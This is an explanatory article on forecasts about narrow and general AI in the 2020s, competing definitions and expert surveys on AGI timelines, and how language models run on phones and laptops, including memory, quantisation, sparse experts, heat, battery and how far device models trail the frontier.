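# Narrow AI in consumer devices in the 2020s, and whether progress toward general AI is steady or sudden

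## What was expected of AI in the 2020s?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing in which people build machines to do things that otherwise require human perception, language or reasoning. Around 2020, many people who followed the field expected AI for particular jobs to spread through phones, computers and household gadgets over the next decade. They expected research toward a machine with the general abilities of a person to advance in small steps, with its goal still decades away. This outlook has no single author and is scattered across market forecasts, academic panels and opinion surveys of researchers, few of which include all of it.

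The outlook combines a claim about products with one about research, and either could be wrong while the other was right. Face and speech recognition might spread across phones in the same years that a laboratory made a sudden leap to general AI. Or research might advance gradually while consumers ignored AI gadgets. The product claim also covers both how much AI would reach people and what type it would be. If phones came to carry AI that could take on almost any request, the analysts who had counted AI phones would be right about the amount, but it would be wrong to call that AI "narrow".

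The research claim confuses speed with steadiness. Progress can be both fast and steady if its rate stays the same from year to year. A distant arrival date for general AI does not imply steady progress either, because researchers could in principle stall for thirty years and then make a jump, meaning a single advance that puts some measure of ability far above its past trend.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and general AI

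Engineers build or train narrow AI for one task or a small family of tasks. The face recognition that unlocks a phone, for example, can do nothing else. A general-purpose model handles many tasks on request. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can use the same underlying model to draft a letter of complaint, translate a recipe and find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work. It would be like a capable remote colleague whom a manager could move from accounts to customer complaints, and who would learn the new job, remember it the next week and ask for help when stuck.

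Published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ on how good a machine must be, and at how many things. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year already qualified, because they could discuss and attempt such a wide range of things. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions for Google DeepMind in *Position: Levels of AGI* and disagreed with them. They accepted that breadth matters, but argued that a model that writes code or does arithmetic unreliably is not yet general in a useful sense.

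Their own proposal is a grid with two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is either narrow, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are theirs, and the general column shows how they rated systems in 2023.

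| Level and standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, emerging: level with an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, competent: at or above the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
| 3, expert: 90th percentile or higher | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
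| 4, exceptional: 99th percentile or higher | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | None |
| 5, superhuman: better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None; this would be superintelligence |

"Narrow" in this scheme refers to breadth, so AlphaFold has the top rating even though it does only one thing. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were therefore rated "emerging", even though they wrote short essays about as well as a competent adult. The scheme leaves out physical work. It rates what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, because law or custom may prevent people from using a capable system.

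Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or fix the share of them that a system must pass, though they guessed that it would be very high but below 100%. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel complained in 2025 that the grid treats generality as a yes-or-no property, and they proposed five grades based on the number and variety of tasks that a system masters. Their complaint is particularly relevant to consumer devices. A voice assistant with a few dozen commands and a small language model that can rewrite, summarise and translate are both some way from general AI, but they differ greatly in breadth, which a grid with two columns cannot show. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the same grid, adds that existing tests neither cover the full range of human cognition nor compare machines with people robustly.

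A second definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), counts a system as AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. It scores ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total, with tests adapted from the kind psychologists give to people. A system that scores 100% is AGI.

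| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

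OpenAI's model doubled its predecessor's total score, mostly through gains in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, but it did not improve at storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as perhaps the worst bottleneck, since a model that cannot retain what it learns has to relearn the context of a job each time. Developers work around the gap by feeding very long documents into a model's working memory or by attaching a search tool, which the researchers say makes a model look more general than it is.

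The total uses equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge are one choice among many. A system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be badly impaired. The tests are in English and graded by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of October 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, so 57% describes the frontier (the best capability of any model at a given date) only as of 2025.

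Both definitions exclude physical skill and measure ability rather than sales or job losses. But they can give different impressions of whether progress is steady or sudden. On the DeepMind scale, a model may improve for years within one level and then cross to the next with a modest further gain, which looks abrupt. On the Hendrycks scale, each new skill adds a point or two, so progress tends to look gradual even if the last missing ability matters far more than the others. Two scores alone cannot show whether progress between them was smooth.

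### Forecasts for devices

The fullest early statement about everyday AI came from Stanford University. Researchers founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence there in the fall of 2014, and it is meant to report every few years for a century. Its first panel, seventeen people led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, considered what AI would do in a typical North American city by 2030. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), described the field as a collection of specialised tools. It found no "general purpose" AI in existence and observed that each application took years of research and careful construction. The panel expected more tools of this kind, including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, machine tutors and delivery robots. In Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030*, Stone predicted that specialised applications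 would become more common and more useful by that year.

In *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*, the chapter on household machines, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) were cautious about robots in the home. Vacuum cleaners were the main robots that had reached homes, and the panel expected the cost of reliable mechanical parts to keep commercial robots to narrow uses for the foreseeable future. The panel was bolder about computing. It pointed to the chips that Qualcomm and Samsung were making for phones and inferred that cheap devices would soon run far more AI on board than anyone had considered in the previous fifteen years. It also thought robot arms might become useful in homes around 2025. Apart from a few dates like that one, the panel made few predictions that a later reader could check.

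Market analysts made numerical forecasts, most of them about on-device AI, which runs on the user's own hardware instead of in a data centre. In January 2018, the research firm Gartner (2018) predicted that 80% of the smartphones shipped in 2022 would have on-device AI, up from 10% in 2017. About two years after the first AI smartphones appeared, Counterpoint Research, which tracks the phone market, forecast that their sales would rise from 190 million in 2018 to 1,250 million in 2022.

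In *Bringing AI to the device* (December 2019), the consulting firm Deloitte forecast that manufacturers would buy more than 750 million chips, or parts of chips, for on-device AI in 2020 and more than 1.5 billion in 2024. Deloitte expected more than a third of 2020's phones to include one. It also expected worldwide phone sales of 1.56 billion in 2020. Counterpoint's figure for 2022 is about 80% of that total, the same share that Gartner had named.

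Deloitte's analysts cited low cost as a reason to expect AI hardware to spread. The AI part of a phone's processor, commonly a neural processing unit (NPU), is a section of the main chip designed for neural-network arithmetic. On one Samsung processor, which cost the company an estimated $70.50, this section took up about 5% of the chip's area, or about $3.50 worth. The AI section cost an estimated $5.10 on an Apple chip and $1.10 on a Huawei chip. At the low end of that range, a maker could add AI hardware to a $250 phone while raising its price by less than 1%.

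Deloitte's list of uses for this hardware includes face recognition, translation, voice assistance and, above all, improving photographs, for example by removing wrinkles. Gartner's ten expected uses are similar, and include unlocking the phone by the way its owner walks or types, judging mood, closing idle apps to save the battery, and noticing that the owner is snoring. Nearly all of these uses are narrow AI in the strict sense. Gartner's analysts said as much for the short term, expecting most uses over the next two years to rely on a single AI technique, with combinations to follow. But the first item on their list was a "Digital Me", a phone that would learn its owner's habits, plan ahead and carry out tasks on the owner's authority. This is much closer to an assistant with general abilities than the usual summary of the period suggests.

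These forecasts have a weakness as evidence about everyday life, because they count capable devices sold rather than how much people use the AI hardware in them. A phone with an idle NPU counts as much as one whose owner relies on it hourly, so a forecast can come true on shipping figures alone. Gartner and Deloitte also sell advice to the industry whose growth they were predicting, which the Stanford panel mostly did not.

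### Forecasts for general AI

In a short 2017 piece for Project Syndicate, Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist who had written on AI since the 1970s, argued that AI would play an ever larger part in daily life as gadgets, appliances and wearable devices came online, along with many more programs that aid or replace human specialists. To those who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, she replied "Dream on". She thought general AI was too difficult, and that while someone might achieve it one day, that day was "certainly not in our foreseeable future". Boden gave no date and offered little argument for this view beyond the difficulty itself.

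Researchers have long been surveyed about when human-level AI might arrive. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Donald Michie polled a lecture audience in London in 1972, and most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away, in 2022 or later. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date they gave for a 50% chance of such a machine was between 2040 and 2050.

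The most quoted survey series began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 researchers replied, 21% of those reached. Their target was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". That is at or near the top level of the DeepMind grid, far above "competent". The resulting date, 2061, is therefore for machines well beyond those that merely equal people at most mental work.

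It helps to know how the researchers arrived at that year. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance the years by which the event had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of happening. The researchers fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's three points, so that Fᵢ(t) is that person's probability of arrival by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n people:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

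The headline year is when F(t), the pooled distribution, reaches 0.5. This can differ from the median researcher's answer, which in 2016 was 2057.

In two surveys closer to 2020, specialists saw no sign that general AI was getting nearer. *Forecasting Transformative AI* surveyed attendees of AI conferences in 2018, who gave a 50% chance that AI systems could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey run in late 2019, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The same researchers also resurveyed some participants from the 2016 survey. Their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance.

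Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the 2016 question, with the same definition, in 2022 and in the fall of 2023, when they had 2,778 respondents (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| Survey | When | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
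| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | 2018 | 90% of human tasks; 99% of them | About 2043; about 2068 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Late 2019 | Every task or almost every task | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | Fall 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released to the public. The later survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

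The dates deserve less trust than the change between survey rounds. Some respondents in each round were asked instead for the year in which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the answers should roughly agree, but in 2023 the pooled answer was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks. The form of the question also mattered. People who named a year for a given probability gave an estimate of 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year gave 34. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave 30 years and those who had studied in North America gave 74. Researchers in the field evidently have no stable date in mind, and the date a survey produces depends partly on its wording. Wording is a less likely explanation for a change between two rounds that asked the question in the same way.

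Respondents also estimated when AI would achieve particular feats. The 2023 group estimated that AI was 22 years away from proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals and 27 years away from solving a long-open problem of the Millennium Prize class. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, three years after that estimate.

The evidence for the "small steps" part of the research claim is thinner than its popularity suggests. The 2016 questionnaire had no question on whether progress toward high-level machine intelligence would be smooth. It did have one on what would happen afterwards, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years. Two-thirds of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Grace and colleagues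 argued in 2017 that single breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in many technologies has been impressively regular. But the Stanford panel had called sixty years of progress in AI itself "patchy and unpredictable".

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, proposed that general AI could take the form of a collection of narrow services. Developers would keep building services, each for a bounded kind of work such as translation or circuit design, and would also automate the building of further services. The collection could in time cover anything that people do, though no single service would be a general mind with aims of its own. Generality would grow as services were added. This suggests gradual progress, but Drexler also expected the automation of AI research to speed it up. General-purpose models fit this account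 poorly, because one trained model now does work that the account would more naturally have divided among many services.

Since 2023, forecasts have moved towards earlier dates for general AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers. Early in 2026, the latest large survey of experts was still the one from fall 2023, so its estimate of 2047 is dated. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and models that extrapolate from computing power both centred on the 2030s. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, estimates had fallen from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025. Some leaders of AI companies expected general AI within one to four years.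 Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differing definitions, but they find that people with the same training, employer and data still reach very different dates. They also warn that hardly any long-range forecasts have reached their target dates, so nobody knows which method to trust.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, has also shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The pace of AI in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Extending that pace to other fields is open to dispute, since a computer can check a proof but most other work can't be checked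 in the same way.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil spoke for the slower side but still gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, 76 years earlier than the date the researchers gave in 2023 for the automation of every occupation.

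## How does AI run inside a phone or laptop, and how far does it trail the best models?

To summarise sixty unread messages in a group chat, a phone can run a model on its own chips or send the messages to a much larger model in a data centre. The iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple (2026) released in September, combines the two approaches. Memory is the tightest limit on the size of a model that runs on a phone, followed by heat and battery charge.

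### From request to answer

Software on the phone first turns the request into numbers. If the owner speaks, a speech-recognition model converts the sound to text. The software adds the messages and an instruction to summarise them, then splits the combined text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of longer ones.

The request then goes to a local model or to a server. On Apple's devices, this depends largely on the feature. Apple runs dictation and Siri's new voices on the phone, but uses servers for image generation and complex reasoning. A local model works without a connection and keeps private messages on the phone. A server can run a far bigger model, but running it costs money. Apple sets daily limits on the features that use its server models and plans to charge for use beyond those limits.

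If the request stays on the phone, the chip passes the tokens through the model's layers. Nearly all of this work is multiplying numbers by the model's weights, or parameters, which are the values set during training, and adding up the results. An NPU does this with many small multiply-and-add circuits that work in parallel on low-precision numbers, which uses less energy than running it on the phone's general-purpose cores. The graphics processor can do the same calculations.

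The chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, so each weight it fetches from memory is used for many tokens. It has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Each pass produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the input for the next pass. The software shows the text on the screen or sends it to a speech model.

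*Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), a set of tests from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes speed results for an iPhone 17 Pro. Running LFM2.5-2.6B, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, the phone took 8.0 seconds to process a 1,024-token prompt and generate 256 more tokens. Liquid AI, which makes the model, ran the speed tests using a method that Artificial Analysis checked.

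Networks built for a single task run much faster than language models. In one result uploaded by a user to the benchmarking service Geekbench (2025), an iPhone's NPU classified about 2,900 images a second. Software Mansion's *Inference Time*, a page of measurements for app developers, lists 7 milliseconds on an iPhone 17 Pro for a small network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers for searching. Such a network needs only one pass per photo or sentence. With 20 million parameters at one byte each, it would take up 20 megabytes. A language model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes (GB) even when compressed, and the chip has to read all of it for every token. A 256-token summary therefore requires the chip to read about 384 GB of data.

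One language model can serve many features. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a small general-purpose model, with about 3 billion parameters, that supports features across Apple's apps and that other developers can use in their own. The iPhone 18 Pro still has Face ID, and its NPU speeds up both photo processing and language models, so narrow and general-purpose AI share the same hardware.

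### Capacity and speed

Memory limits a language model in two ways. The weights must fit, and the chip must be able to read them quickly enough. The space they need is

bytes of weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

and the speed has a ceiling of

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

where bandwidth is the amount of data that the chip can read from memory each second. Active weights are those that the model uses for a given token. In an ordinary "dense" model, all of them are active. At 4 bits each, 3 billion parameters take 1.5 GB, so a phone with a bandwidth of 60 GB a second can generate at most 40 tokens a second.

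Some models are sparse. Their designers divide most of the weights into blocks, known as experts, and a small network called a router picks a few blocks for each token. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Active weights | Ceiling at 60 GB/s | Fits in a 12 GB phone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
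| 3 billion, dense | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 40 tokens/s | Yes |
| 9 billion, dense | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 13 tokens/s | Yes, but tightly |
| 70 billion, dense | 35 GB | 35 GB | 1.7 tokens/s, if it fitted | No |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 40 tokens/s, if it fitted | No |

The Qwen model could run as fast as the 3-billion-parameter model, but it needs more than ten times the memory. A laptop with 32 GB of memory can hold it, but a phone can't. Extra memory alone would be little help for the 70-billion-parameter model, which would generate fewer than two tokens a second at a memory bandwidth of 60 GB a second.

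Apple has announced that the iPhone 18 Pro's chip has 50% more memory bandwidth than the previous one, without giving either figure in gigabytes. If the older chip managed 60 GB a second, the new one would manage 90, and the ceiling for the 3-billion-parameter model would rise to 60 tokens a second. As a rough check, Krause (2026), in *Millie 2*, used the new phone to run a sparse model that uses 6.7 billion parameters per token, most of them stored at between 3 and 4.5 bits, and got 14.1 tokens a second. That speed requires reading between 36 and 53 GB of weights a second, so 60 GB a second is realistic for a current phone.

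Actual speeds can fall far below the ceiling. On the iPhone 17 Pro, Artificial Analysis measured 14 tokens a second for Nanbeige4.2-3B, a third of the formula's maximum for a model of its size. Its memory use peaked at 4.0 GB, much more than the 1.5 GB in the table. Part of the extra memory holds a record of earlier tokens for the model to refer back to. In Krause's model, this record takes 1,088 bytes per token in each of twelve layers, which is little for a short message but comes to 13.1 GB for a document of a million tokens.

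The speed limit also reduces the benefit of a bigger NPU. Apple doubled the number of NPU cores in the iPhone 18 Pro, which should shorten the time the phone takes to process a long prompt. The extra cores do much less to speed up generating the answer, because cores spend much of that time waiting for data.

### Fitting a model into less memory

Engineers usually train a model with 16 bits or more for each weight. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits, and it helps with both limits, because smaller weights take up less space and less time to read. Krause divides most of the weights into groups of 128. Each group has one scale *s*, and each weight in it has a short code *c*, so that

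weight ≈ s × c

The three-bit version allows eight codes: −8, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 8. If the scale is 0.1, weights of 0.31, −0.12 and 0.52 become codes 3, −1 and 5, which the chip turns back into 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. The shared scale raises the average to only 3.07 bits per weight.

A single unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for its whole group. If the group above also contained a weight of 4.0, the scale would have to rise to 0.5 to reach it, and 0.31 and −0.12 would become 0.5 and −0.5. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, reports that Meta dealt with this in the small versions of its Llama 3.2 model by rotating the weights mathematically, which spreads out extreme values. Engineers can also include the rounding in training so that the model adjusts to it, as Apple does for its current models.

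How much rounding degrades a model depends on how coarse the rounding is. Krause compared the original 177-billion-parameter model with the three-bit version and a more coarsely rounded one, in which most weights can only be −1, 0 or 1.

| | Original | Three-bit | Three-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Roughly 354 GB at 16 bits | 56.3 GB | 36.9 GB |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90.4% | 91.9% | 84.3% |
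| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 91.2% | 90.5% | 83.3% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.6% | 77.4% | 75.2% |

The three-bit version's lead on the science questions is three questions out of 198, so it is probably due to chance. The three-value version's drop of about six to eight points on the science and programming tests is real. Krause ran these tests on data-centre chips under the phone's restrictions and separately checked that the phone's predictions closely matched those from the chips.

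Distillation is a way of training a small or compressed model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training a model sees only which token came next in a piece of text. A teacher supplies its probability for every possible token, which contains much more information. After "the capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 95% and Sydney 3%, and the student thereby learns that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Lima. One measure of how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's *p* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

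D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log[p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens *x*, and the result is zero when the two agree exactly. Krause used the original model as the teacher for the compressed version and adjusted only the scales, not the codes. For the three-bit version, this took about 39 million tokens of text, far fewer than training a model from scratch requires. One company's models can also be distilled from another's. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple's current models are distilled from Google's Gemini models, though the companies have not specified which ones.

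### Models larger than the phone's memory

A phone has far more storage than working memory. The cheapest iPhone 18 Pro, for example, has 256 GB of storage and 12 GB of memory. A sparse model too big for memory could therefore stay in storage, with the phone fetching experts as it needs them, but storage is much slower to read than memory.

Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, tried this with Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The weights took 20.4 GB, somewhat more than the simple formula gives, because the file includes scales, an image-processing part and some weights at higher precision. The model has 40 layers with 256 experts each and uses eight per layer, so each token uses 320 experts, or about 570 megabytes. The phone generated two to three tokens a second at best, and about 1.8 to 2.1 in longer runs. Memory use stayed below 3 GB, which overcame the capacity limit, but the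 phone ran at less than a tenth of the speed its memory would have allowed.

Keeping recently used experts in memory helps only if there is room for enough of them. In Shams's recordings, the model always used at least 312 other experts before reusing one. With about 540 megabytes set aside, the phone could hold 303, so a rule that discarded the least recently used expert removed every one before its next use. With about 600 megabytes, it could hold 341, and the expert was already in memory for nearly 39% of requests. At the smaller size, discarding experts at random worked better than discarding the least recently used.

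AFM 3 Core Advanced, which Apple described in June 2026, keeps 20 billion parameters in storage and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the feature. A small part of the model reads the prompt and selects a set of experts, which are groups of weights. The phone loads these into memory alongside a large block of weights that are always active, and together they work as a dense model. The phone reselects experts only occasionally during the answer, so it doesn't have to fetch weights for every token. At 4 bits per parameter, the active part would take 0.5 to 2 GB. The model runs only on Apple's most capable chips. Apple also has a simpler dense model, AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters.

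Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%, with no preference on the rest. With 1 billion active parameters, the larger model scored 4.15 out of 5 for its voices, against 3.87 for the existing system, and graders preferred its dictation by 44.7% to 17.6%. These comparisons are all with Apple's earlier products, so they show improvement but not how far the models trail the best ones.

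Krause does fetch experts for each token, but while the phone is still working on one layer, the software estimates which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them from storage. It also adds a bonus to the score of any expert already in memory, so it often picks a slightly less suitable expert that is available immediately. It makes the final choice only among experts in memory. The bonus cut the typical number of missing experts from five to one per layer for each token. As a result, a model five times the size of the one Shams used ran about five times as fast, on a phone one generation newer.

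The common rule that a phone can run only a few billion parameters describes ordinary practice rather than a physical limit. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the usual maximum on 2026's flagship phones at roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Krause's model has 177 billion, but it takes up more than a fifth of the storage on the cheapest iPhone 18 Pro. It is also slow to process new text. After a very long document, the phone needed four and a half minutes to process another 16,384 tokens.

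### Heat and battery

A phone has no fan, and its chip slows down if it gets too hot. Krause's three-bit model averaged 13.7 tokens a second over its first 512 tokens but 8.8 over 8,192, probably in part because of heat. For the tests with million-token documents, Krause cooled the iPhone with a fan. Shams planned fourteen consecutive requests but stopped after the twelfth, when the phone's thermal reading rose above normal. For the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple moved the memory out of the heat's path and tripled the surface area of the vapour chamber, a flat sealed vessel that spreads heat. Apple says the redesign improves sustained performance by up to 40%.

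Continuous use would drain the battery within an afternoon. In an hour without a fan or charger, the three-value version of Krause's model generated 29,001 tokens while the charge fell from 75% to 40%. At about 830 tokens per percentage point, a 256-token summary would use roughly 0.3% of the battery, plus whatever the phone used to process the prompt. Shams estimated that 512 tokens used 1.9% of the charge, or about 260 tokens per point. Krause's phone generated about three times as many tokens per point with a far larger model, although the phones have different batteries and neither measurement is precise. This drain hardly matters for an occasional summary, but it would for an assistant that worked in the background all day.

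### More ability from the same number of parameters

AI on phones has also improved because models of a given size have become more capable. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in February 2023 with 65 billion parameters, scores 109.7. Seven months later, Mistral 7B reached 111.8 with about a ninth as many parameters. By April 2024, Microsoft's phi-3-mini had reached 117.0 with 3.8 billion parameters, and it fits on a phone when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Small models have clearly improved, though the margins of error for their scores are wide, at roughly 108 to 121 for phi-3-mini.

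The improvement was somewhat uneven. Among models with 7 billion parameters, Meta's gained only two points between February and July 2023, and then Mistral's beat them by thirteen in September. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, Llama 3 8B scored 30% in April 2024 and EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, a Korean model of similar size, scored 62.6% in March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Between the two, developers had learned to train "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. The gain therefore came partly from generating more tokens, which phones have limited capacity to do.

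Training has become more efficient too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given test score at the frontier has fallen five- to tenfold a year, although competition between companies accounts for some of this. These gains also benefit models in data centres, so better small models do not by themselves bring devices closer to the frontier.

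### How far devices trail the frontier

One way to measure the lag is to find the first model of any size that outscored a given on-device model. The table does this with scores that Epoch AI collected up to September 2026.

| Device-sized model | Released | ECI | First model to score higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3-mini 3.8B | April 2024 | 117.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 months |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
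| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

Only phi-3-mini is small enough to run normally on a phone. The others need a strong personal computer, and their lag seems to have grown from a few months to a year or more. This trend is uncertain because small changes in score can shift the lag by months. If gpt-oss-20b had scored 0.2 points lower, the first model ahead of it would have been o1-mini, and gpt-oss-20b's lag would have been eleven months. Epoch's 90% interval for the Qwen model runs from 142.1 to 148.1. A score at the low end would mean a lag of sixteen months, and a score at the high end would mean eight.

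Epoch AI has studied home computers, using data up to August 2025. It first worked out the largest model that fits on one gaming graphics card. On a card with 24 GB (22.4 GiB) of memory, it set aside 6.6 GiB for the record of earlier tokens and 2.0 GiB for other software, which left room for about 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A newer 32 GB card, which costs under $2,500, can hold about 40 billion. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best models within these limits and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average time between the lines.

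| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, a rating of users' preferences | 12.4 months |

These figures are averages over about two years, while the ECI table compares single models, so the longer lags of April 2026 do not contradict them.

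The evidence for phones is thinner because the ECI data include no phone-sized models released after 2024, so the comparisons here use scores on individual tests. Hunyuan 4B, which the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025, scored 61.1% on GPQA Diamond, which o1-mini had passed eleven months earlier. It scored 51.9% on MMLU-Pro, which Claude 3 Opus had passed at least seventeen months earlier. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis tested models at the precision that phones use. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67% on GPQA Diamond, which OpenAI's o1 had beaten about 21 months before. The larger Qwen3.5 9B, which needs 6.9 GB of a phone's memory, scored 79%, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten 17 months before. These last two lags are measured to the test date and would be shorter if measured to each model's release. Across these comparisons, phone-sized models were between about one and two years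 behind.

The gap is wider in everyday use. Artificial Analysis also scored the models on what they could finish in one minute on an iPhone 17 Pro. Nanbeige4.2-3B generates only about 850 tokens in that time, too few to complete most of its reasoning, and its average over five tests fell from 63 to 18. The best score within one minute was 47, from a sparse model that uses about a billion parameters per token. Small models also store few facts. The best of those tested answered only 15% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly.

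A more serious objection to all these lags is that developers may tune small models to the tests. Epoch's researchers raise this themselves and say the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than their figures. Their results give this some support, since devices trail by twelve months in users' preferences but by only six or seven on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail by about four to six months when the test data are public and eight to ten when they are private and so harder to train on. The comparison covers open models of all sizes, so it does not show how much small ones gain from tuning. But GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are both public, so it would be reasonable to add a few months to the lags above.

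Most of the lag comes from model size, not a shortage of good open models. According to Epoch AI, the best open models of any size have trailed the frontier by an average of four months on the ECI since January 2026, compared with twelve to fifteen months for the two that fit a home computer. A computer with enough memory could therefore run a model much closer to the frontier. Krause's experiment suggests the same is true of phones. Its score of 91.9% on GPQA Diamond in November 2026 is higher than any in Epoch's frontier data up to August 2025, so it was less than about fifteen months behind on that test.

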